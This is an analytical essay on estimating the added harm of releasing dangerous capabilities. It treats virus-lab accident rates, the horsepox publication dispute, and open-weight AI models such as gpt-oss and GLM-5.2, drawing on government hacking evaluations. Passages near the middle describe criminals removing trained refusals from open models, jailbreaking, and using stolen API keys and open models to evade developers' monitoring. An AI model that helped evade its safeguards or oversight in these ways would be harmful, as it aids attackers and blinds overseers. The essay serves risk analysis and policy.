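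In an intermediate case, about half of each developer's 1% chance of causing a disaster comes from a flaw they all share, and the other half comes from its own mistakes. Two developers then have a 1.5% chance of at least one disaster, compared with 1.99% if their risks were independent, and ten have a 5.4% chance, compared with 9.56%. The second developer adds about half as much risk as it would if the risks were independent.

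Uncertainty has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a new training method is perfectly safe and a 10% chance that everyone who uses it runs a 10% risk of disaster. Each developer's risk is 1% on average, but the chance of at least one disaster among ten developers is about 6.5%. Extra developers add no risk if the method is safe, but seven are enough to make a disaster more likely than not if it is unsafe.

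Shared causes don't lower the expected number of disasters, which stays at 0.1 for ten developers who each have a 1% chance of causing one. They make it less likely that any disaster happens, but more likely that several happen together. This lowers the total risk of a catastrophe that can happen only once. But it may make things worse for accidents that need cleaning up, since ten failures in one week are harder to deal with than ten spread over a decade.

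### Laboratory accidents and published methods

Virus research illustrates the rules best because scientists have tried to measure the risk from each laboratory. In the early 2010s, researchers altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, a stand-in for people. The US government paused funding for such experiments in 2014. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause and estimated the chance of an accidental pandemic.

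US records of laboratories registered to work with especially dangerous organisms show that four workers in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, caught infections at work from 2004 to 2010. The records covered about 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory operating for one year), so the rate was about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Estimates of the chance that one infection with a transmissible flu virus would spread worldwide ranged from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the infection rate by these estimates gives a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year of starting a pandemic.

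Lipsitch and Inglesby put the death toll of such a pandemic at between 2 million and 1.4 billion, and the expected deaths at between 2,000 and 1.4 million per laboratory-year. (Multiplying the lowest probability by the lowest death toll gives 200, not 2,000.) They said their estimate might be too high, for example because many flu laboratories take extra precautions and a virus adapted to ferrets might not spread well between people. They said it might also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, which dilutes the rate, and because some countries have laxer standards than the United States.

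Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, applied the at-least-one formula to the same 0.2% chance of an escape per laboratory per year. Ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18% chance of at least one escape. Simple addition gives 20%, so at this level the risks are still close to additive. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, also got "nearly 20%".

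As a worst case, Klotz and Sylvester used 2.4% a year, derived from an official risk assessment for a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas. That assessment concerned foot-and-mouth disease, so applying it to flu is questionable. At this rate, the chance of at least one escape in ten years is 91%. Simple addition gives 240%, which is impossible as a probability but corresponds to the expected number of escapes, 2.4.

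In their final step, Klotz and Sylvester multiplied the 91% by a 30% chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic, and got 27%. But that treats all the escapes as one. If each escape has its own 30% chance, every laboratory-year carries a 0.72% chance of a pandemic. Under the same worst-case assumptions, a hundred laboratory-years then carry a chance of about 51%, nearly twice their figure.

Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret experiments, thought that all such estimates were far too high. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he pointed out that none of the recorded infections involved a virus and that the calculations ignored the precautions in his own laboratory. He began with a rate of less than one infection per 70,000 worker-years. He divided this by ten to allow for sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs, and reduced it further for vaccination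 and antiviral drugs. He also lowered the earlier estimates of the chance that an infected worker would pass on the virus, dividing them by 100 because a treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by 2 because the virus was adapted to ferrets. He concluded that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years.

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby called Fouchier's infection rates "conceptually and statistically invalid". He had left out infections with bacteria but kept the years of work by laboratories that study bacteria. And when researchers have seen no cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three divided by the number of laboratory-years. Even if all 2,044 laboratory-years had been spent on viruses, that would allow a rate of 0.15%,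 not far below the original 0.2%. Lipsitch and Inglesby also called the factor of ten arbitrary and said that Fouchier was counting some of the protection twice, because many of the workers behind the 0.2% figure already had vaccines and prompt treatment.

Their most important objection is that Fouchier multiplied his safeguards' failure probabilities together as if the safeguards failed independently, when a single cause can defeat several of them. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff took dangerous material out of a high-security laboratory believing it was harmless. A mistake like that bypasses the cabinets, the trained staff and the quarantine at once. Suppose three safeguards each fail once in 100 times. If they are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. If one kind of mistake bypasses all three once in 1,000 times,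 they fail together about a thousand times as often. Shared causes therefore make a disaster more likely when they affect several safeguards of one developer, even though they make at least one disaster less likely when they affect several developers.

The Kansas laboratory had the same problem. Its first assessment estimated the chance of an escape at about 70% over 50 years, and a revised assessment lowered this to 0.11%. According to Klotz and Sylvester, a National Research Council committee rejected the lower figure partly because of the revised assessment's "inappropriate treatment of dependencies".

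Fouchier is right that an average across laboratories may overstate the risk from one built specially for this work. But no calculation of this kind is reliable enough to support a figure of 33 billion years. Someone who is 99% sure that Fouchier is right and gives a 1% chance to Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, 0.01% a year, should put the risk at about one in a million per laboratory-year, some 33,000 times Fouchier's figure. The range from 0.01% to 0.1% a year is a reasonable starting point for an ordinary level 3 laboratory. The risk at an unusually careful one is probably lower, but nobody has yet established by how much.

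The number of accidents grows with the number of laboratories, whatever the exact rate. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports 38 laboratories at the highest safety level in 2010 and 2011. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports 51 in 2023, with three more under construction and 15 planned. It also lists laboratory-associated outbreaks of SARS in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, which were separate accidents with the same virus.

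Because such small risks are nearly additive, halving the risk at every laboratory does as much good as closing half of them. Cohen and colleagues simulated the spread of a virus like the original COVID-19 strain after one laboratory worker catches it. Without routine testing, the chance of an outbreak of 50 or more infections was 42%. Weekly testing of workers reduced it to 20–30%, depending on the tests' accuracy and how quickly infected workers were isolated.

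Published methods follow the maximum rule instead. Once one laboratory has published a way to make a virus more transmissible, anyone with the skill can try to follow it, and a second paper describing the same method adds little. If nine laboratories keep the method secret and a tenth publishes it, the secrecy of the other nine does almost nothing to prevent misuse. Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that published knowledge "will be available forever", so the risk depends on who might be able to use it at any time in the future. By contrast, a laboratory that closes stops adding to the risk of accidents once it has destroyed its samples.

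*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* treats the two alike in its estimate. It starts from a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that US research of this kind accidentally causes a pandemic. It doubles this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies by four on the assumption that three-quarters of the research takes place in other countries. The result is 0.016% to 0.8% a year. Multiplying by four makes sense for accidents and for thefts by a laboratory's own staff, but not for misuse of published methods, which a terrorist can read wherever the research took place.

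Publication also makes accidents more likely by increasing the number of laboratories doing the work. Lipsitch and Galvani warn that published data on these viruses make it easier for less regulated laboratories to do the same work. If a paper led five more laboratories to take it up, and each had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year, the annual chance of a pandemic would rise by about 0.05 to 0.5 percentage points. So a second paper that doesn't increase the risk of misuse can still increase the total risk if it draws in laboratories that the first one didn't. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, wanted to limit the work to a few special laboratories with extraordinary precautions. This would reduce accidents but wouldn't prevent the misuse of methods that are already public.

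### Sorting AI harms by rule

Before applying a rule for combining harms, an analyst of AI has to work out what to count. For loss of control, this is the number of developers; for dangerous advice, the number of people exposed; and for conflict, the number of states or groups that hold the capability. One open release can raise that last number from 2 to 50, which raises the number of pairs that could fight each other from 1 to 1,225. A second open release of an equally capable model would then add no pairs, because everyone who wants the capability already has it.

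The choice of rule isn't always clear. If people could contain an escaped system and repair the damage, escapes could happen more than once, and the sum rule would fit better than the at-least-one rule. If escaped systems helped each other, their harms would also interact. Misuse by beginners may follow the maximum rule less closely than misuse by experts, because beginners are less likely to end up with the most dangerous product.

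One release usually causes several of these harms at once. Suppose A and B, in different countries, run equally capable AI models as services with weak safeguards, and C, in a third country, launches an identical service. The presence of A and B makes C's marginal harm zero in only one row of the table. To find C's total marginal harm, an analyst has to work out each row separately, convert the results to a common unit such as expected deaths, and add them up.

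| Harm | Rule | What the nth developer adds | What C adds in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice to users | Sum | Its own harm, hₙ | 50 people harmed a year, if it has 500,000 new users and harms one in 10,000 |
| Expert misuse | Maximum | max(0, hₙ − previous highest) | Nothing, if attackers can already get the same help from A or B |
| Loss of control | At least one disaster | pₙ times the chance that no earlier developer has caused a disaster | 0.98 percentage points, if each developer has an independent 1% chance |
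| Conflict between holders | Interaction | n − 1 new pairs | Two new pairs, on top of the one between A's country and B's |

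## Checking whether an existing product could be used instead

In the last example, C's service added nothing to expert misuse only because attackers could already get the same help from A or B. Whether attackers can get the same help elsewhere depends on the attackers as well as on the products.

### Three conditions, and some others

Williams and colleagues explain why they doubt each of their three conditions. Misusers may not know about the existing product, because nobody has published what it can do for a criminal. A terrorist may therefore choose a famous model over an obscure one that would help him more. If the famous model's developer drops its safeguards because the obscure model has none, the terrorist gets help that in practice he didn't have before.

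Switching probably takes little money or effort in most cases, but some models need more computing power than others or are harder to connect to other software. Moving from a closed model to an open one can be especially difficult, because the user has to find machines and keep the model running. Companies do this when the savings are large. According to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, the online bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from closed models to Chinese open ones and cut its coding costs by 90%. But a small-time extortionist may not have technical staff to handle the move, as a bank does.

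Misusers may also gain from having both products. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe on its own. A developer who tests a new model alone, or compares its scores with an older model's, will miss this. Suppose a gang can get into 20% of hospitals with either A's program or B's, but 26% with both. If the gang already has A's program, B's release lets it into another 6% of hospitals, even though the two programs are equally good.

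Williams and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete. Price and ease of use affect whether people can switch, how many people try, and how often. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a study by the security company Bitsight of 16 criminal forums, where one reseller advertised a Chinese open model, GLM, at $0.053 per million input tokens (fragments of text), against $1.12 from the official service. At that price, the same budget buys about 21 times as many input tokens. Ease of use matters most for beginners, who may get nowhere without a polished program, whereas an expert can get the same result from a handful of awkward tools.

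### When only some misusers have a substitute

Let H be the harm that a new product would cause if it were the only one of its kind, and let s be the share of would-be misusers who could already do as well with something else. The added harm is (1 − s) × H. B's hospital program would cause 40 extra break-ins a year if nothing similar existed, so it would add 4 if s is 90%. The figure of 2 in the earlier sections corresponds to an s of 95%.

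Small errors in s matter a lot when s is high, since lowering s from 95% to 90% doubles the added harm. The added harm can also be large even when s is high. If a product on its own would cause 100,000 expected deaths, an s of 99% still leaves 1,000 added expected deaths.

An analyst can estimate s from the separate conditions. Suppose 80% of extortionists know about A's program and 75% of those could get it working. Both percentages are high, but multiplying them gives an s of only 60%, so B's release would add 16 break-ins.

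The formula treats all misusers as equally harmful. If they aren't, s should be a share of the harm rather than of the people. Suppose 10 out of 100 extortionists have no substitute, and each of them would do five times as much damage as each of the other 90. Those 10 would account for 50 of the 140 units of damage, so 36% of the stand-alone harm would remain instead of 10%. If the 10 were beginners who would mostly fail, less than 10% would remain. If someone could do half as much damage with the existing product, half of their harm counts as replaceable.

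Two further effects can make the added harm larger than (1 − s) × H. The first is that people may do more harm with both products than with either alone. If s is 90%, the extortionists who already have an equally good program account for 36 of the 40 break-ins. If also having B's program makes them 10% more successful, that adds 3.6 break-ins.

The other is that a cheaper or easier product can draw in new misusers. H and s describe people who were already looking for such a program. Suppose there are 100 of them, each responsible for 0.4 extra break-ins a year, and B's program is so cheap that another 50 people take up extortion at the same rate. The newcomers add 20 break-ins a year, which brings the total added by B's release to 27.6 (4 + 3.6 + 20), nearly seven times what the simple formula gives. This happens only if price was what kept the newcomers out. They would still need a way to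 collect a ransom without getting caught, and a cheaper hacking program doesn't provide one.

### Does monitoring make a closed model a poor substitute?

In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2, a model that can carry out long programming tasks with little supervision. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe argued that this removed one of the obstacles that had kept attackers from making full use of AI. (Mythos is Anthropic's hacking-capable model, which is available only under restricted access.) Until then, attackers who wanted to use a leading model had to keep setting up fake accounts and coax the model into helping. The model's developer also logged what they did, so if it later discovered them, defenders could learn their methods, goals and targets. Attackers can run GLM-5.2 privately on eight specialised chips and fine-tune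 it to agree to anything.

If Saxe is right, counting a closed model as a full substitute for an open one makes s too high. Suppose 90% of attackers could get the help they need from a monitored model, but only a third of those would accept the monitoring. Then s is 30%, and an equally capable open model adds 70% of its stand-alone harm instead of 10%. This problem doesn't arise when an open model substitutes for a monitored one, because the attacker gives up no secrecy by switching.

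Some misusers do accept monitoring, or don't think about it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the misuse of Anthropic's Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic discovered this partly because it runs the model itself, and it banned and reported the accounts. Monitoring hadn't deterred these users, but nobody can count the people it did deter, because they left no logs.

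Bitsight's study covers February to August 2026, the months before and after the release of GLM-5.2. Mentions of open models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply over that period. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums ranked models by how readily they complied with requests, and some members themselves removed the models' trained refusals. Saxe had also predicted a black market in access to open models. The reseller's advertisement suggests that one is forming, and this would spare attackers the cost of the chips.

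Other findings from the same study fit his argument less well. Jailbreaking was still the most discussed topic, and discussion of it grew by about three-quarters. One seller offered a scanning tool that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys, the codes that identify a paying customer. The key's owner gets the bill, and investigators who trace the account find the owner first. The AI company can still see the requests, so a stolen key probably hides attackers' identities better than their methods. What criminals discuss on forums may also differ from what they do. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49%, which Help Net Security attributes partly to police takedowns and moves to closed channels.

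A reader of Saxe's post wondered why attackers hadn't used DeepSeek V4, an earlier open model, as much as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The reader suggested that large models are hard to run and that companies hosting them may also monitor their customers. If so, attackers stayed on closed models because switching was difficult, even when they would have preferred privacy.

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, repeated on 1 July that attackers were unlikely to rely heavily on models where dedicated teams would watch and block them. He also acknowledged that AI had so far mostly improved existing tactics, with no "huge discontinuity" in attacks. This is weak evidence either way, because GLM-5.2 had been out for only two weeks. He adds that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation by traditional means. If so,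 the best attackers already had a substitute, and monitoring mattered mainly for less skilled attackers, who would also find it hardest to run a large model on their own chips.

Saxe's argument is therefore most convincing for mid-level attackers, who need AI's help, have methods worth hiding and can run an open model or pay someone who does. (He doesn't want fewer open releases. He thinks nobody can stop these capabilities from spreading and that defenders should get the strongest models.) For attackers as a whole, a monitored model is a partial substitute for an open one, and nobody has measured how good a substitute it is.

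### OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other models

In August 2025 OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss. To estimate how much harm the release might add, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed a technically skilled misuser who could spend millions of dollars on computing. In biology, they compared the fine-tuned model with three existing open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

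On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as OpenAI released it. The fine-tuned version was generally the best of the open models, though often by very little. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge that written protocols leave out, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 at finding mistakes in protocols, and clearly ahead of all three existing open models on a new troubleshooting test. On further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher on average than DeepSeek R1, which also had a web browser.

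For hacking, o3 was the only comparison, and no version of gpt-oss beat it on any test. On five simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless the testers gave it hints. By Saxe's argument, an open release shouldn't be compared with a monitored model like o3. The choice of comparison made little difference here, because a model that can't break into a simple simulated network without hints is unlikely to add much harm from hacking, even if attackers have no substitute.

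Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, and that its marginal risk was small. They didn't fine-tune the rival models in the same way, so they probably underestimated the substitutes, which makes their conclusion safer. However, they judged marginal risk only by test scores, and they acknowledge that a model might also be easier to fine-tune or run, or make fewer things up. A misuser might prefer gpt-oss for any of these reasons. They also warn that risk could creep up over a series of open releases. All of them worked for OpenAI, and their results contributed to its decision to release the model, so an outside test would carry more weight.

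### The US government's assessment of GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after the model's release. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It compared GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is also open, and with three closed American models. CAISI turned off the closed models' outer safeguards, which ordinary users face, to measure what those models could do. The table gives four of the nine tests.

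| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4% | no score | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3% | about 32% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 43.8% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| School competition mathematics | 98.6% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 100% | 99.5% |

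CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking capabilities of any open model at release, at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. This is less than its reputation suggested. On the browser test, it scored little more than half as much as GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, although Saxe had written that many people rated it as good or nearly as good as those models. CAISI also found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a private programming test that it couldn't have seen in training, whereas Z.AI placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

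GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI sent it, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack with no stated bad purpose. Anyone who runs the model privately can also remove the refusals.

If another developer published an open model with the same abilities as GLM-5.2, it would add little misuse unless it was cheaper or easier to use, because attackers could use GLM-5.2 instead without losing any privacy. A developer who published a model as capable as Mythos Preview couldn't make that argument, because GLM-5.2 scores far lower on both hacking tests.

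It is harder to tell how much GLM-5.2 itself added. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the closest existing open model in the table, was somewhat weaker at hacking puzzles and about equal at rewriting programs. CAISI gives no DeepSeek score for the browser test, the one most like the attacks that worry Saxe, so the assessment doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 gave attackers something they couldn't already run in private.

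### What equal test scores show

If two models score equally well on a realistic test of a task, an expert who knows about both and can run them could probably use either for that task. The scores don't measure how many misusers are in that position, how much each model costs them, or what they could do with both.

Even models with equal scores can differ in capability. All five models in the table scored between 97% and 100% in mathematics because the test was too easy to separate them, and every model scored 0% on OpenAI's simulated networks because that test was too hard. A developer who chooses tests that are too easy or too hard can make almost any existing model look like a substitute. Two models can also match on one task and differ widely on another. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, GLM-5.2's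 successor nearly matched Mythos at attacking software flaws, succeeding in 12% of attempts compared with Mythos's 14%. But the successor completed only three of 13 longer attack scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

A lower score doesn't rule out substitution either. A criminal who wants convincing phishing emails may do just as well with last year's model, because the task doesn't need the new model's better abilities. In that case, the older model is a full substitute for the new one in phishing but a poor substitute in breaking into a well-defended network, so an analyst needs a separate value of s for each kind of misuse.

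A more direct test would be to give one group the old product, a similar group the new one and a third similar group both, then compare what they achieve. The results would reflect ease of use and the gains from combining the products, but not the effects of price, awareness of the products or fear of getting caught.

### The horsepox dispute

Biologists had a similar argument about a January 2018 paper in which researchers at the University of Alberta described how they had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox doesn't cause significant disease in people, but it is related to smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before a global vaccination campaign eradicated it. Critics feared that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox. Its defenders replied that such a person could already have learned as much from earlier papers.

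Noyce and Evans, who had done the experiments, wrote in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018) that the world is full of talented scientists who could extract the knowledge from existing publications without a blueprint. They added that the work was still difficult and required advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. Thiel, the academic editor of the paper reporting the experiments, agreed in *Synthetic viruses* (2018) that other scientists had already reported the individual steps. In the formula's terms, the defenders were claiming that s was close to 1 among people able to do the work, and that hardly anyone else could use the paper.

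Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, replied that nobody had previously published a synthesis of a virus so closely related to smallpox. The horsepox paper reduced uncertainty about whether the work was possible and described how the researchers had dealt with problems. He quoted Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who advises the World Health Organization on smallpox, who said he wouldn't have known how to do some of the things in it. Some virologists saw no major technical advance, but Inglesby thought it was still unwise to put the full details in one place.

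Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, accepted that specialists already knew such viruses could be made, but argued that most other people would not have made the connection until news coverage of the paper explained it to them. This is the awareness condition again, although according to that paper, few of the people who learned of the possibility from a newspaper could have acted on it.

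In *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018) took a position in between. They thought the paper might help only experienced scientists, who would still need time, money and further research, because what works for horsepox may not work for smallpox. That would limit the number of potential misusers, which is somewhat reassuring. But experienced scientists are also the most likely to succeed, so a small improvement in their chances could matter more than a large improvement in an amateur's.

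The authors make a good case that the paper contained little that specialists couldn't have found elsewhere, but they don't show that it was no use to them. Scattered papers take more skill and effort to use than a single account of a successful project, so the earlier literature was only a partial substitute. None of these writers estimated how close a substitute it was, so the two sides could agree on what the earlier papers contained and still disagree about whether to publish.

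The paper's benefits may also have been available by other means. The researchers hoped that horsepox would make a safer smallpox vaccine. In *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, Koblentz (2018) considered the scientific case for this plan weak and the business case weaker. Inglesby reports that the CDC already had a horsepox strain and would have been willing to share it, which would have made the synthesis unnecessary for vaccine research. That strain would not have provided the other benefit Noyce and Evans claimed, better tools for engineering viruses to treat cancer.

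## Estimating how much sooner a release brings the harm

A product that has no substitute today may have one in six months. Once another developer releases something equally useful to misusers, the misuse would happen anyway, so the earlier release adds only the misuse that occurs before then. If a release causes r units of harm a month and the next equivalent release is g months away, the added harm is r × g.

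If nobody has yet published a hacking program, A's program would cause 40 extra break-ins a year at the hospitals. But if B is certain to publish an equally good program six months later, A's release adds only 20 break-ins in total, however long the two programs then stay in use.

The formula fits harms that follow the maximum rule, but not the harm from a careless chatbot, which continues for as long as people use it, whatever others release. The formula also needs a correction if the later product only partly replaces the earlier one. If B's program suits 95% of extortionists and the analyst counts harm over five years, A's release adds six full months of harm and then 5% of the monthly harm for another 54 months. That comes to 8.7 months of harm, or 29 break-ins.

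### The chance that nobody else releases

A developer can rarely be certain that someone else will release. Let q be the probability that another developer releases within T months, and let g be the average wait in months if that happens. If nobody else releases, the first release adds harm for all T months. The expected added harm across both cases is r[qg + (1 − q)T].

With a wait of 6 months, a horizon of 60 months and a q of 90%, the first term is 5.4 months and the second is 6 months. The release adds an expected 11.4 months of harm, or 38 break-ins. Over half of that comes from the 10% chance that nobody else would have released. A developer who reasons that "someone will do it within six months anyway" is probably right, but leaves out that part of the harm.

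Small changes in q therefore matter. At 99%, the release adds about 6.5 months of harm, and at 50% it adds 33. The horizon matters too, since doubling it to ten years raises the 11.4 months to 17.4. An analyst can get a smaller answer by picking a shorter horizon, so the choice should be justified. The horizon should end when the release would stop doing harm for some other reason, for example because the hospitals have replaced the machines that the program attacks.

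The wait, g, should be an average, not the most likely value. If there is an 80% chance that a rival releases in 4 months and a 20% chance that it takes 24, the average is 8 months, twice the most likely value. The average is often higher because a project can be delayed by years but can't finish before today.

The wait also ends only when the rival's product gives misusers the same opportunities. If the rival matches A's program in two months but offers its version only through a monitored service, extortionists who want privacy will still have to wait.

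### How the number of developers affects the first arrival

Each additional developer shortens the average wait for the technology, but by less than the one before. Suppose n developers work independently on the same technology. Each succeeds at a constant rate λ, so its chance of success in the next week doesn't depend on how long it has been trying. The chance that a given developer has not succeeded after t months is e^(−λt), and its average time to success is 1/λ. If λ is 1/24 per month, for example, the average is 24 months.

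Because the developers are independent, the chance that none of them has succeeded after t months is e^(−λt) multiplied by itself n times, which is e^(−nλt). This is the formula for a single developer working at n times the rate, so the first success comes after 1/(nλ) months on average. With one more developer, the average is 1/((n + 1)λ) months. The extra developer therefore brings the first success forward by the difference, which is 1/(n(n + 1)λ) months on average.

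| Number of developers | Average months to first success | Months by which the last one brings it forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | n/a |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.27 |
| 11 | 2.18 | 0.22 |

If every developer publishes as soon as it succeeds, adding a third developer brings the break-ins at the hospitals forward by four months, which adds about 13 break-ins. Adding an eleventh brings them forward by about a week, which adds less than one.

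The last column is right for a developer deciding whether to start work, but too low for one that has already succeeded before anyone else. In a field of eleven, if the eleventh developer comes first, the other ten need another 2.4 months on average to produce the next success, so its release adds 2.4 months of harm. If it doesn't come first, its release adds nothing. Its chance of being first is one in eleven, and one eleventh of 2.4 is the 0.22 in the table. A company that has finished before its rivals should therefore use the full average wait until the next success. In a field of three, that wait is 12 months, compared with 4 in the table.

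Not every developer that succeeds will publish. If only one in four would, ten developers are equivalent to two and a half that always publish, and the first open release comes after 9.6 months instead of 2.4. An analyst who counts every company able to build a technology will therefore predict too early a date for the next open release.

### When developers copy each other

A constant rate suits a search that depends on luck but poorly describes a project that runs to a schedule. If every developer finishes between 23 and 25 months from now, with each date equally likely, a third developer brings the first arrival forward by only five days and an eleventh by about half a day. The developers may also all be waiting for the same breakthrough, such as a better training method. Extra developers who can't speed up the breakthrough shorten only the work that comes after it.

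Copying causes a more serious error. A release shows rivals that the technology is possible, and they may be able to study it or build on it. With AI models, they can also train a new model on an existing one's outputs (distillation). Suppose B would need 12 months to write a hacking program alone, but can copy A's within four months of its release. An observer who sees B's program appear four months after A's will estimate the added harm at 4r. Without A's release, though, nobody would have had such a program until 12 months later, so the added harm is 12r.

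The formula depends on how long the wait would have been without the release, which observers can't measure once the release has happened. If followers copy the first release, they catch up sooner than they would have without it, so measured lags (the time between one developer reaching a capability and another reaching or releasing it) understate the harm that the first release adds.

A restricted release can also bring harm forward if other developers copy the model. If A offers its model only as a monitored service, and B uses the service's outputs to publish an open model after 6 months instead of 10, A's launch has brought the misuse of B's model forward by 4 months. Counting only the misuse of A's own service would leave out this effect.

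### How far open AI models trail closed ones

Researchers have measured how long open AI models take to match closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first such estimate for hacking in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each of which may have been the best open model at hacking when it came out, and looked for earlier closed models with similar results.

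AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website, at four levels of difficulty. The easiest tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, and the eight hardest typically require someone with ten or more years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. (CAISI had also placed GLM-5.2 near Opus 4.6.) DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

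The second kind of test was a simulated network that a model had to attack from start to finish without help. One such network, "The Last Ones", represents a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't even get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models at hacking. AISI puts less weight on these results because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no defenders watching them, unlike a well-run company's network.

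Together, the tests suggest a lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI's earlier internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 showed a lag of 6 to 10 months. AISI thinks it may slightly underestimate the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

The open models were also much cheaper. The table compares costs, at the developers' advertised prices, on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

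| Open model | Earlier closed model | Lag | Cost per task, open model | Cost per task, closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 | $12.50 |

A 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either closed model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Because more misusers can afford it, an open model that arrives four months later may do more harm each month than the closed model would have done if its developer had published it, and that extra harm is attributable to the later release.

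Other measurements are similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index of capability, which combines many tests. For hacking alone, the lag seems to be longer. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months across 291 tasks. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed models in hacking. It isn't clear whether the lag has widened again since AISI's study, because AISI and Epoch AI used different tests.

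These lags are the obvious estimates of g for a company considering publishing the best closed model of the day, but they all measure how long open models took to match earlier closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score. By that measure GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, because it scored 51 on a general index and GPT-5.4 had reached that score in March. But the best closed model in June scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long an open model would take to reach that.

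The gap between the best open and closed models has averaged 8 points on Epoch AI's index since January. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. If open developers improve by 8 points at OpenAI's pace, a company that publishes today's best closed model will make an open model that capable available more than eight months sooner, about twice the measured lag. Open developers might be faster, since someone else has already found a way to make those improvements.

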